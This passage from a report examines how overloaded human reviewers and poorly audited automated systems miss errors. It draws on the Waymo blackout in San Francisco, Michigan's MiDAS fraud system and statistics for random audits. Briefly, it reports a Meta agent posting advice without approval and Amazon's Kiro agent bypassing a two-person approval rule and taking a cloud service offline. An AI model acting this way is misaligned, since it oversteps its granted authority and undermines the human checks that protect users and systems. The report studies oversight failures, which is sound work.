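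But a large team can also be close to overload while waits are still short. Suppose each review takes a minute on average, so the 70 reviewers can handle 70 cases a minute. At 95% utilisation, a case waits about ten seconds, and the manager has no reason to worry. If arrivals then rise to 84 cases a minute, 20% more than the team can handle, the formula no longer applies, because the queue keeps growing by 14 cases a minute. After an hour, 840 cases are waiting and a new one will wait 12 minutes.

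A surge like this is unlikely if exceptions are independent, but much more likely if one event can turn hundreds of routine cases into exceptions at once. Staff can't foresee such an event from the monthly average escalation rate. A team can also overload itself, as the claims office would if it adopted a stricter threshold without hiring anyone.

Reviewers under this pressure can work faster but make careless decisions, and the queue may then never grow long enough for anyone to notice a problem.

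### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they also send a request to a remote assistance agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait until they get an answer.

That had worked well enough in smaller outages. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests to the agents, who fell behind. Some cars stood at intersections and in traffic lanes with their hazard lights on.

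Waymo (2026) gave most of the numbers in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees robotaxi services. Three weeks earlier it had claimed they were confidential, and Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that it refused to release them. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the Commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops had nothing to do with dark signals, and that it can't always be sure the help was necessary.

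*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which SFMTA wrote with the fire, police and emergency departments, gives the city's account. The two filings and the text messages reproduced in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) give a fairly full timeline.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
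| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to its depot because its own facilities are losing power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual volume |
| 5:14 p.m. | The city dispatches an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher phones Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew in Chinatown, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
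| 5:46 p.m. | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire truck |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |
| 8:24 p.m. | The chief executive texts the mayor that all the locations are clear |

Waymo suspended the service nearly an hour after requests surged, but the suspension didn't remove its cars from the streets.

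A second queue, for Waymo's emergency services hotline, was failing at the same time. The city needed the hotline because the cars weren't getting answers. Between about 3 p.m. and 8 p.m., city dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

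The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the Saturday before. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked public transport, and one bus or tram lost 41 minutes. SFMTA thinks the true numbers were higher because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. It also says it can't always separate the harm the cars did from the harm the blackout would have done anyway.

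SFCTA, the county transportation authority, appears to have counted stops as cars when it said in its summary of a March 2026 city hearing that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Some other accounts give the same figure.

The events of that evening fit the queueing arithmetic well. Waymo (2026), a post on remote assistance, reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Those figures are from February 2026, and the December numbers may have been different. One agent for every 43 cars may be enough on an ordinary day, because cars in Phoenix and San Francisco rarely need help for the same reason at the same moment, but in a blackout many cars do. If all 829 cars had requested help at once and 70 agents had done nothing else, each agent would have had about 12 cars to answer. Each car could then have requested help again at the next dark signal, a few blocks away.

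Many of those requests were probably false escalations. Waymo says its cars can recognise dark signals confidently in most situations, and that it set up the confirmation requests out of caution in its early days. The requests were manageable with a small fleet, but by December 2025 Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

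The 5 p.m. surge explains only part of the trouble. Firefighters had to move a car at the substation more than two hours earlier, and dispatchers were calling the hotline by about 3 p.m. SFMTA also describes an emergency in June 2025 when dispatchers called the hotline five times without an effective response and the mayor had to text the company. Part of the problem seems to have been an understaffed hotline, and the blackout made it much worse.

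### Waymo's fixes and the critics

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context so that they send fewer requests about dark signals. A sudden rise in such requests now triggers an internal alert so that staff can act sooner. At the March hearing, the company apologised and said it had given hotline staff more training and introduced a way to prioritise the most urgent problems.

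Fewer requests mean a shorter queue, but also more dark signals that cars cross without anyone confirming that it is safe. Waymo is accepting some risk of missed exceptions to avoid false escalations. This seems a reasonable tradeoff for dark signals, given more than 7,000 crossings and over 96% of the stops ending without a retrieval. It wouldn't necessarily help when requests surge for another reason. An earthquake might produce hundreds of requests about rubble, which a system that counts requests about traffic lights would not detect.

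Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". He and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that companies with large fleets should have to prove they can handle large-scale failures before getting permits. Cummings also wants the federal government to require backup remote operations.

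In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suspects that robotaxi companies manage requests badly when they get more than they can handle. Some of the stopped cars were blocking other stopped cars. If car A blocks car B, an agent who answers B first wastes the effort, so answering requests in the order they arrive makes the jam last longer. Smith labels this as speculation, but Waymo later introduced a priority system, which suggests he was at least partly right.

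Waymo told the Commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for its new rules. San Francisco disagreed and asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, joint exercises with city agencies, and data on where and how long cars stop. At the March hearing, company representatives still declined to reveal how long stopped cars had blocked traffic or the ratio of remote staff to cars.

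### What officials have done since

Officials have established many of the blackout's effects, but the explanation of its cause still comes mostly from Waymo. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that stranded driverless cars had become common, but that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses them, knew about the incidents only from social media and the news.

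Under the DMV's new rules, companies must report such incidents, including whether several of their cars were stuck at once and whether a car blocked emergency crews. The DMV can also cut a company's fleet, area or hours without suspending its permit. Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

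The reporting rule has a large gap for studying overloaded reviewers. It covers a car that stops in a traffic lane and can't continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, in person or remotely. It doesn't cover a car that blocks an intersection for 15 minutes while waiting for an agent's answer and then drives on. Of the 1,593 stops in the blackout, more than 1,500 ended with the car driving on. SFCTA counts at least 63 manual retrievals, and some of those cars were parked out of the way, so the DMV would have learned of at most 4% of the stops.

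Faster answers are not always better. During Senator Markey's 2026 investigation of remote assistance, companies told his office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. The senator's report says a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this claim.

Robotaxis have since blocked San Francisco's streets again. CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week* describes cars stalled in traffic after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, three days after the new emergency rules took effect. Some reportedly ran out of battery power, and tow trucks took hours to reach them through the same traffic. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city in November after cars got stuck on flooded streets. Neither report establishes that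 agents were overloaded again, but both events affected many cars at once for a reason other than dark traffic lights.

### What EU law expects of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is meant to prevent some of these failures. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse its decisions, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

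Article 26 also requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly beforehand. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits or setting health insurance prices. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Most coding agents are not high-risk under the Act, and cars come under separate EU vehicle rules, so Article 14 would not apply directly to Claude Code or a robotaxi.

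Where Article 14 does apply, it deals with judgment much better than with time or workload. A provider could meet many of its demands with a clear screen, a good manual and a stop button. It sets no minimum time per case, no maximum number of cases per reviewer and no limit on how long a case may wait. A regulator could argue that oversight at 1.2 seconds a case isn't "effective", and would probably be right, but could not cite a number in the law to support the argument.

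## How does one wrongly routed case become many errors?

The claims office makes 36 wrong decisions a day on missed exceptions. Counting each as a single error, as this report has done so far, understates the total, because a wrong decision can lead to more errors in four ways. People and software that handle the case later can rely on the decision as fact. The fault that caused it can produce the same error in every similar case. An AI agent can base its next actions on it. And if the office retrains its router only on cases that people reviewed, the training data will leave out the mistake, so the router cannot learn from it.

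### When a decision becomes a fact

Suppose a garage inflates a repair bill, the router treats the claim as routine, and the AI approves it with 71% confidence. The claims database lists the claim as "approved", and the payment system pays the garage. The software that sets premiums adds the bill to its data on the cost of that type of repair. When the garage sends its next invoice, a fraud check finds one more approved claim in the garage's history and gives it a lower risk score.

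Each of these later systems may be working as designed. They all received the word "approved", just as they would have if a reviewer had spent an hour on the phone to the garage. The office could also pass on the AI's confidence and whether a person had looked at the case, but somebody would then have to design the later systems to use that information.

Something like this seems to have happened in 2025 at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which used an AI tool to sort job applicants' résumés. Recruits with police experience took four weeks of online training, while the rest took an eight-week course in person, according to Police1, a news site for police officers. The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training* reported that two unnamed officials had told NBC News that the tool put people without police experience in the online course,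 and that some reached field offices without proper training. According to the NBC text held by the AI Incident Database, the tool selected anyone with the word "officer" on their résumé, including compliance officers and people who wrote that they hoped to become ICE officers.

ICE found the error more than a month into its hiring surge, and staff then reviewed the résumés by hand. The officials said that field offices give officers more training before they go out on the street and that the misclassified recruits most likely received it, so this training may have limited the harm. The tool may explain only part of the problem, because an internal watchdog concluded that the Department of Homeland Security had hired and trained deportation officers too quickly, according to the Associated Press's *Trump's ICE hiring surge came with cuts to officer training, watchdog finds* (2026).

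Telling people an output comes from an AI doesn't always stop them from relying on it. In March 2026, an engineer at Meta asked an in-house AI agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the incorrect advice, and for almost two hours engineers had access to company and user data they weren't authorised to see. According to Futurism, which drew on reports in The Information and The Verge, Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

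Meta replied that nobody had mishandled user data, that the agent had only answered a question, and that the employee knew the answer came from a bot and could have checked it. That may all be true, but the engineer's approval was the point at which a person should have checked the answer, and the employee who acted on it had no particular reason to know that this check hadn't happened.

### One fault, many cases

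Software applies the same rule or model to every claim, so a single routing error repeats across all claims of the same kind. If an update causes the router to treat claims for a new type of battery as routine, it does so in every branch from the first day and keeps doing so. When 100 clerks process claims by hand, they make different mistakes, and one clerk's misunderstanding affects only the claims that clerk handles.

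Repeated errors have one advantage: they have something in common, so once somebody finds one bad battery claim, the office can search for the rest. It couldn't find the unrelated mistakes of 100 clerks this way.

### Actions built on the first mistake

An AI agent works from a record of what it has already done, so an early mistake becomes part of the evidence for later steps. Suppose an agent tidying a customer database finds two entries for "J. Martin" at one address and merges them, although they belong to a father and son. The agent then cancels one of their two policies as a duplicate, refunds the premium and sends a letter confirming the change. Each of these actions is reasonable given the merged entry. A router that checks them against the database will find nothing wrong, because the agent has already changed the database.

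The earlier example of a 47-step task shows how much this can matter. With a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, the expected number of bad steps is 0.47 if each mistake stands alone. Now suppose that a mistake spoils every step after it. With *ε* for the chance of a mistake at each step, step *i* is sound only if none of the first *i* steps went wrong, which has probability (1 − *ε*)^*i*. The expected number of bad steps in a task of *n* steps is then the sum, over all *i* from 1 to *n*, of

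1 − (1 − *ε*)^*i*

For 47 steps and *ε* = 0.01, this comes to about 9.7, roughly 20 times as many. Most runs would still contain no mistakes, but runs with a mistake would average about 26 bad steps.

That is a worst case, because agents sometimes notice their mistakes and many steps don't depend on earlier ones. Larwood and colleagues point out that some ways of arranging a system amplify an error and others damp it. An agent would probably discover that there were two Martins if it went back to the original policy documents before cancelling anything, but it would not if it consulted only its own notes.

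The later actions can also affect people who have nothing to do with the agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure and finds all 12 both among agents that worked closely with their users and among those that worked mostly alone. But some of the agents working mostly alone harmed people who had never used them, and some caused harm that nobody could undo. In one case, Amazon's Kiro agent, which had inherited an engineer's elevated access, was supposed to fix a bug. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. These incidents come from public databases built largely on press reports, so they show what can happen but give little idea of how often.

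### Retraining on reviewed cases only

The claims office's 40 missed exceptions a day stay in the automatic stream with the AI's decisions attached.

The office can retrain its router on the reviewed claims alone, but then the router gets no examples of the exceptions it missed. Or the office can add the claims from the automatic stream and count the AI's decisions on them as correct, which trains the router to treat 36 wrong decisions a day as right. The second option is worse, even though it produces a much larger and more impressive dataset.

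Waiting for more reviews doesn't solve the problem, because reviewers label only the claims that the router escalates. If the router never escalates a certain kind of claim, even ten years of reviews will contain no examples of that kind. The damage is smaller if the missed exceptions closely resemble ones that reviewers do see, because the router may learn to recognise them from those examples.

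Reviewed cases can also lead a team to adjust the router in the wrong direction. About 75% of the claims that reach reviewers are false escalations, so a manager who looked only at the review queue would reasonably conclude that the router was too cautious.

Suppose the manager loosens it, which halves the false escalations but raises the share of exceptions missed from 20% to 30%. The review queue shrinks from 650 claims to 385, and 36% of them are now real exceptions, up from 25%. The router has improved by every number the reviewers can see, but the office's wrong decisions have risen from 58 a day to 71. The next round of retraining will start from this router, with even fewer exceptions to learn from. To correct the router, the office needs labels for cases that the router didn't escalate. Random audits, in which people check a random sample of the automatic stream, can provide those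 labels.

### What delay costs

This continues until somebody notices the fault. If the office makes *r* wrong decisions a day on missed exceptions and takes *T* days to detect the fault, it makes *r* · *T* wrong decisions in total. At 36 a day for 30 days, that is 1,080 wrong decisions, not counting anything they triggered.

The triggered errors grow faster. Suppose each wrong decision triggers one further error, such as another payment to the same garage, for every 30 days it stands. Decisions made on the first day have stood for 30 days and those made yesterday for one, so the average is about 15. The total standing time of all the wrong decisions is therefore roughly *r* · *T*² / 2.

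| Days until detection | Wrong decisions | Further errors triggered |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 252 | about 29 |
| 30 | 1,080 | about 540 |
| 60 | 2,160 | about 2,160 |
| 90 | 3,240 | about 4,860 |

Doubling the time it takes to detect the fault doubles the wrong decisions and quadruples the errors they trigger. At this hypothetical rate, the triggered errors outnumber the wrong decisions after 60 days. Detecting the fault in 10 days instead of 30 would prevent as many wrong decisions as cutting the router's miss rate by two-thirds, and more of the errors they trigger.

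### How Michigan's MiDAS decided who had committed fraud

On 1 October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits. The agency took 22 months, until August 2015, to stop using it to decide fraud cases automatically.

MiDAS was software that followed chains of if-then rules, which its makers called logic trees, rather than learning from data. The most detailed account of these logic trees is the *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in a lawsuit by five former claimants.

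The process usually began with a comparison of wages and benefits. The agency asked employers to break down each worker's pay by week, but many reported only a total for the quarter. MiDAS then divided the total equally over 13 weeks. Suppose someone earned $1,300 a week for five weeks, lost the job and honestly claimed benefits for the other eight. The employer would report $6,500, and MiDAS would assign $500 to every week, including the eight without work. The claimant would appear to have hidden $4,000 in wages.

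MiDAS flagged such cases and sent the claimant a questionnaire. One question asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information. Another asked why they believed they were entitled to benefits and offered a list of answers. Anyone who chose "I needed the money" counted as guilty of intentional fraud under the rules, even if they had answered no to the first question. Anyone who failed to reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post also counted as guilty.

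Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS could not judge. Nearly every case in which the evidence of fraud was a missing form or an averaged wage was therefore an exception, but the rules handled it as routine. This was partly deliberate, because one of the contractors, CSG, had recommended automation to overcome staff's reluctance to make fraud findings. Staff thought such findings were too harsh on claimants.

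### What followed automatically

After a finding of fraud, MiDAS sent notices and a bill. The claimant owed the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, or twice the amount for a first finding involving less than $500. Interest ran at 1% a month. One plaintiff, Patti Jo Cahoo, received a bill for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. If nobody appealed within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment. If the claimant still didn't pay, it issued orders to intercept their state and federal tax refunds. If those didn't cover the debt, the agency took money from their wages.

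At each stage, the finding counted as settled fact. For small sums, the penalty for a second finding was double that for a first, so one wrong finding could increase the next penalty. An agency employee swore that when she decided a man's case in 2014, the information she had included a fraud finding from 2012. The agency eventually reversed its findings against him. In January 2017, the agency cited Cahoo's alleged fraud when it asked a bankruptcy court not to cancel her debt. About a month later, it overturned the fraud finding.

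The state also drew on the penalties to help balance its budget. The fund that received them, along with the interest, grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Legislators had just taken $10 million from it for the budget. MiDAS can't account for all of the fund's growth, some of which may have come before the system was introduced.

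### How many findings were wrong

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later rechecked the unappealed fraud findings from those 22 months and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The reversal counts below are calculated from the percentages in that document.

| How the original decision was made | Cases | Findings reversed | Share reversed |
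|---|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| Flagged by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |
| All unappealed cases | 62,784 | about 44,100 | 70% |

The computer therefore produced about 51 findings a day that the agency later reversed, somewhat more than the 36 a day in the hypothetical claims office. News reports often give an error rate of 93%, which comes from an earlier stage of the review. That rate applies to about 22,000 cases that the computer decided alone, according to the Associated Press (2017).

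Investigators may partly explain why the error rate was half as high in the cases they handled, but those cases could have been different to begin with. Human involvement was also often slight. Staff could make a fraud finding themselves by following the same logic trees, and a case could count as having human involvement because somebody typed in a claimant's answers. This makes it hard to separate automated cases from those with human involvement. The agency once estimated that only about 14.8% of its findings might have come from what another group of plaintiffs called "auto-adjudication", although its own review classified 64% of the unappealed cases as decided by the computer.

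A reversal rate of 44% is very high for cases that an investigator could have stopped. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down the first 6,872 reversals in this group. In 72% of them, or about 4,900, the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter. This one faulty rule produced the same error thousands of times, even though the cases were passed to a person.

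A claimant whose fraud finding was reversed could still owe money. The agency says that in most reversals, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. It also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so some of those people may have been overpaid too. Reversal still mattered a great deal to them, because someone overpaid $1,000 through an honest mistake would repay $1,000, while someone found to have committed fraud would owe $5,000 plus interest.

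An AI system might avoid some of these errors by reading a written explanation, or by flagging identical weekly earnings across 13 weeks as implausible when the person claimed benefits for eight of them. But if a language model wrongly inferred guilt from an unanswered letter, the same notices and seizures could follow just as quickly. The fault might also take longer to find, since an auditor could read the MiDAS rule about unreturned questionnaires but might find no equivalent rule to read in a trained model.

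### Why appeals catch only part of the damage

Too few claimants appealed to expose the problem early. Appeals resolved only 4,955 of the fraud cases from the period, while 62,784 were never appealed. An error rate estimated from successful appeals could not have exceeded about 7%, but the agency's review reversed about 65% of all the findings, even without counting any overturned on appeal.

Some people didn't appeal because they didn't know about the finding. MiDAS could go back six years, so it sent questionnaires to people who had long since stopped receiving benefits and had little reason to check their online accounts. Emails told them to check those accounts but didn't mention fraud. When the post office returned letters as undeliverable, MiDAS kept sending more to the same address. According to the federal court, many people found out only after the appeal deadline had passed. One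 woman, who had moved to a homeless shelter, said she learned of the finding when the agency took her tax refund.

The court was more cautious about individual stories. Claimants were responsible for keeping their addresses current, and records showed that somebody had checked Cahoo's account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding. She admitted regularly deleting the agency's emails and not reading its letters.

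People who did know had trouble contesting the decision. Claimants received two notices with the same title and form number, often with different case numbers, and neither referred to the other. The notices didn't explain why the agency believed the claimant had acted intentionally, and they didn't mention that it could accept a late appeal for good cause.

Even a prompt appeal might not prevent the loss. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) takes the claimants' version of events as true for the purposes of the ruling. In that version, Grant Bauserman protested on time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency took his tax refund six months later and only afterwards concluded that he had been eligible. Teddy Broe's notices had gone to an online account that he no longer used, and the agency first rejected his appeal as late. Both men eventually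 got their money back. To settle a separate federal lawsuit in 2017, the agency agreed to send fraud findings by post as well as email and to keep delaying collection during appeals, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

Compensation was slower still and reached fewer people. The federal judge refused to let the five plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected, partly because people's experiences of MiDAS differed too much. Bauserman's case went through the state courts and ended in a $20 million settlement. The court gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic decisions stopped, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bridge Michigan reports that about 3,200 people had joined the suit, an average of $6,250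 each before legal fees. The agency says its system's errors led to false accusations against about 40,000 people, but the settlement covered only those who had paid, or lost tax refunds, without a chance to present their side, as Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) explains.

Appeals also miss errors in people's favor, because people contest only decisions that hurt them. The Michigan appeals could reveal false accusations but not fraud that MiDAS had overlooked. In the claims office, a customer may well complain if the AI refuses a valid claim, but a garage that is paid for an inflated bill will not, so the office could go on paying the garage's inflated bills for years.

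## How can anyone find the exceptions that were missed?

Checking the review queue reveals false escalations but not missed exceptions. In the claims office, reviewers would find the same 160 exceptions and 490 false escalations whether the router had missed no exceptions that day or 400. To tell the difference, somebody has to check claims the router left to the AI.

### Why the cases people check are misleading

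Medicine has the same problem. Doctors rarely take a biopsy from a patient whose scan looks normal, so they seldom learn how many diseased patients the scan missed. If researchers judge the scan only on patients who had a biopsy, their results have partial verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example with 500 patients. The last column below shows each group's biopsy results scaled up to the whole group.

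| Scan result | Patients | Biopsies | Disease found | Estimated disease in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan seems to detect 50 of 55 cases of disease, or 91%. But doctors took biopsies from 75% of patients with abnormal scans and only 10% of those with normal scans. The usual correction, which Begg and Greenes proposed in 1983, scales the biopsy results up to all patients, as in the last column. The 50 cases found in 75% of the abnormal scans imply about 67 in all of them, and the five cases among 40 normal scans imply 50 among 400. The scan therefore detected about 67 of 117 cases, or 57%. If the scan were a router and an abnormal result meant escalation, its miss rate would be 43% rather than the 9% suggested by the biopsied patients alone.

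Despite the bias, the share of positive results that are correct is still accurate if the test result alone determines who gets checked, as *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains. The claims office can therefore trust its finding that about 25% of escalated claims are exceptions. If other information also influences who gets checked, this share can be wrong too. A manager who checks automatic claims that look odd to her may find plenty of errors, but she can't assume that the remaining claims have the same error rate.

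The correction is also fragile when people have checked few of the cases that matter. In the example above, finding one diseased patient instead of two among the 40 normal scans would raise the corrected detection rate from 77% to 87%. Cronin and Vickers found a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% detection after correction. Of its 435 participants, 122 had the definitive examination, and a single missed case among them would have cut the figure to 70%.

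Computer scientists call a related difficulty the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases them, so nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done. The paper's method, contraction, relies on some judges releasing more people than others. It starts with the defendants whom a lenient judge released and removes those rated riskiest by the algorithm being tested, until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. It then counts how many of the rest failed to return and compares the result with the stricter judge's record.

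An insurer could try something similar if its branches received similar claims but used different thresholds. The branch that escalated the most would have human decisions on the kinds of claims that other branches left to the AI. The insurer couldn't make this comparison if every branch used the same threshold.

Standard statistical corrections often fail under selective labels, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018). A correction can give extra weight to checked cases that resemble unchecked ones, but this doesn't help when nobody has checked any case of that kind. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process it is supposed to improve. A random audit avoids this problem by giving every case handled automatically a chance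 of being checked.

### How many claims to audit

The claims office makes about 45.3 wrong decisions a day among 9,350 automatic ones, so the share that are wrong, *w*, is about 0.48%. The chance that *n* randomly chosen claims include no errors is (1 − *w*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to be no more than 0.05, which gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *w*) ≈ 617

About nine of the 45 errors are on routine claims, so an error found in an audit may not be a missed exception. The office would need to audit about 700 claims to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 40 missed exceptions.

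Checking 617 claims is nearly a full day's work for the reviewers. Spread over 30 days, that is about 21 claims a day, or 3% more work. On average, they would find the first error after about ten days.

Measuring the error rate takes far more work than finding one error. An audit of 617 claims would find about three errors on average. If it found exactly three, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.4%, or about 9 to 130 wrong decisions a day. To estimate the rate to within a fifth of its true value, the office would have to audit almost 20,000 claims.

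An audit that finds no errors is also informative, but it doesn't show that the error rate is zero. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind surgeons that if something has not happened in *n* cases, and *n* is more than 30, its true rate could still be as high as 3/*n* at the 95% confidence level. The 3 is a rounded value of −ln 0.05. After 600 claims with no errors, the rate could still be as high as 0.5%, slightly more than the office's actual rate.

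Small audits can't support strong claims. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), two experts checked 24 randomly chosen items that a language model had extracted from clinical trial documents. The sample excluded the 40 items with the lowest confidence. The experts agreed with the model on all 24, which is a good sign, but an error rate of almost 12% would still produce no errors in that many items one time in 20.

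### Checking risky cases more often

In a simple random audit, most of the claims checked are obviously fine. A stratified audit divides the automatically handled claims into groups and checks the riskier groups more heavily.

Suppose 935 of the office's automatic claims are unusual, such as those involving a new type of policy, and these contain 30 of the day's 45 errors. If the office audits 300 of the unusual claims and 300 of the other 8,415, it can expect to find about ten errors, compared with about three in a simple random audit of 600 claims.

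But ten errors in 600 claims doesn't mean that 1.7% of all automatic claims are wrong, because the audit deliberately included too many unusual ones. To correct for this, the office divides each error it finds by the probability *π* that the audit would include that claim:

estimated wrong decisions = sum of 1/*π* over all the errors found

Each error the audit finds on an unusual claim represents about 3.1 errors (935/300), and each one it finds on an ordinary claim represents about 28 (8,415/300). If the audit finds ten errors on unusual claims and none on ordinary ones, the estimate is 31 wrong decisions a day. One error on an ordinary claim would raise the estimate to 59. The office finds more errors to learn from, but its estimate of the total still depends heavily on the claims it considers safe.

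Finding missed exceptions requires every case to have some chance of being checked. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for customer-service agents in which software flags chats that show signs of trouble and a further step confirms which are bad. Chats the software doesn't flag count as neither good nor bad. The paper correctly treats the rate of confirmed bad chats as a lower limit on the true rate, since software that missed more bad chats would also lower the confirmed rate.

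*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) reports an audit that shows why reviewing accepted cases matters. An AI model answered questions about heart disease, and a second model checked each claim in the answers against European treatment guidelines, accepting 14,274 claims. A practising doctor then reviewed 100 of them blind and found five errors: two among 89 randomly chosen claims and three among 11 that another AI model had disputed. After reweighting, the estimated error rate was 3.2%, with a 95% range of 0.7% to 6.7%.

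An error rate of 3.2% implies that the checker missed about 460 wrong claims. The team also examined all 606 claims that the checker had initially rejected and found that 284 were real hallucinations. If the two counts cover the same runs, the checker probably missed more errors than it caught. But the audit is consistent with anywhere from about 100 to 960 missed errors. It also covered a research system rather than a live service, and one doctor judged the whole sample.

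### Other ways to find missed exceptions

Random audits are not the only option, and the alternatives fail in different ways.

| Method | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel human processing | Errors nobody complains about, including unexpected kinds | Errors that the person makes too |
| Planted test cases | Failures on known kinds of exception | Kinds the testers didn't think of |
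| Later outcomes | Errors with visible consequences | Errors that help the person affected or take years to show |
| Alarms for changed inputs | New or suddenly more common kinds of case | Faults that were there from the start |

In parallel processing, a person decides some of the automatic cases without seeing the AI's answers, and the organisation compares the person's answers with the AI's. AITIC, a breast-screening trial, used paired reading. Parallel processing takes more work than a quick check, but it also shows how well people do on the same cases as the AI. A router that compares human and AI performance requires this information.

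Human checks can also find errors that the AI cannot flag. In the simulation of US food assistance in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, the AI missed some types of error even when it detected every error of the types it could recognise. With the less reliable reviewers, 17 jurisdictions reached the target when only flagged cases were reviewed, compared with 24 when unflagged cases could also get an ordinary review.

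Planted cases are useful because the testers already know the right answer. Zheng and colleagues wrote each healthcare episode in a clean version and in versions with missing, outdated or conflicting information, to see which problem led to a missed escalation. The models handled outdated summaries much better than contradictions.

A good score on planted cases can mean only that a team has fixed the problems it planted. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) deliberately damaged files to test the automatic checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished its work. Once repaired, the checks accepted none of 209 damaged examples. The same checks accepted 23.3% of examples with new types of damage. Planted cases also can't show how often a problem comes up in real work.

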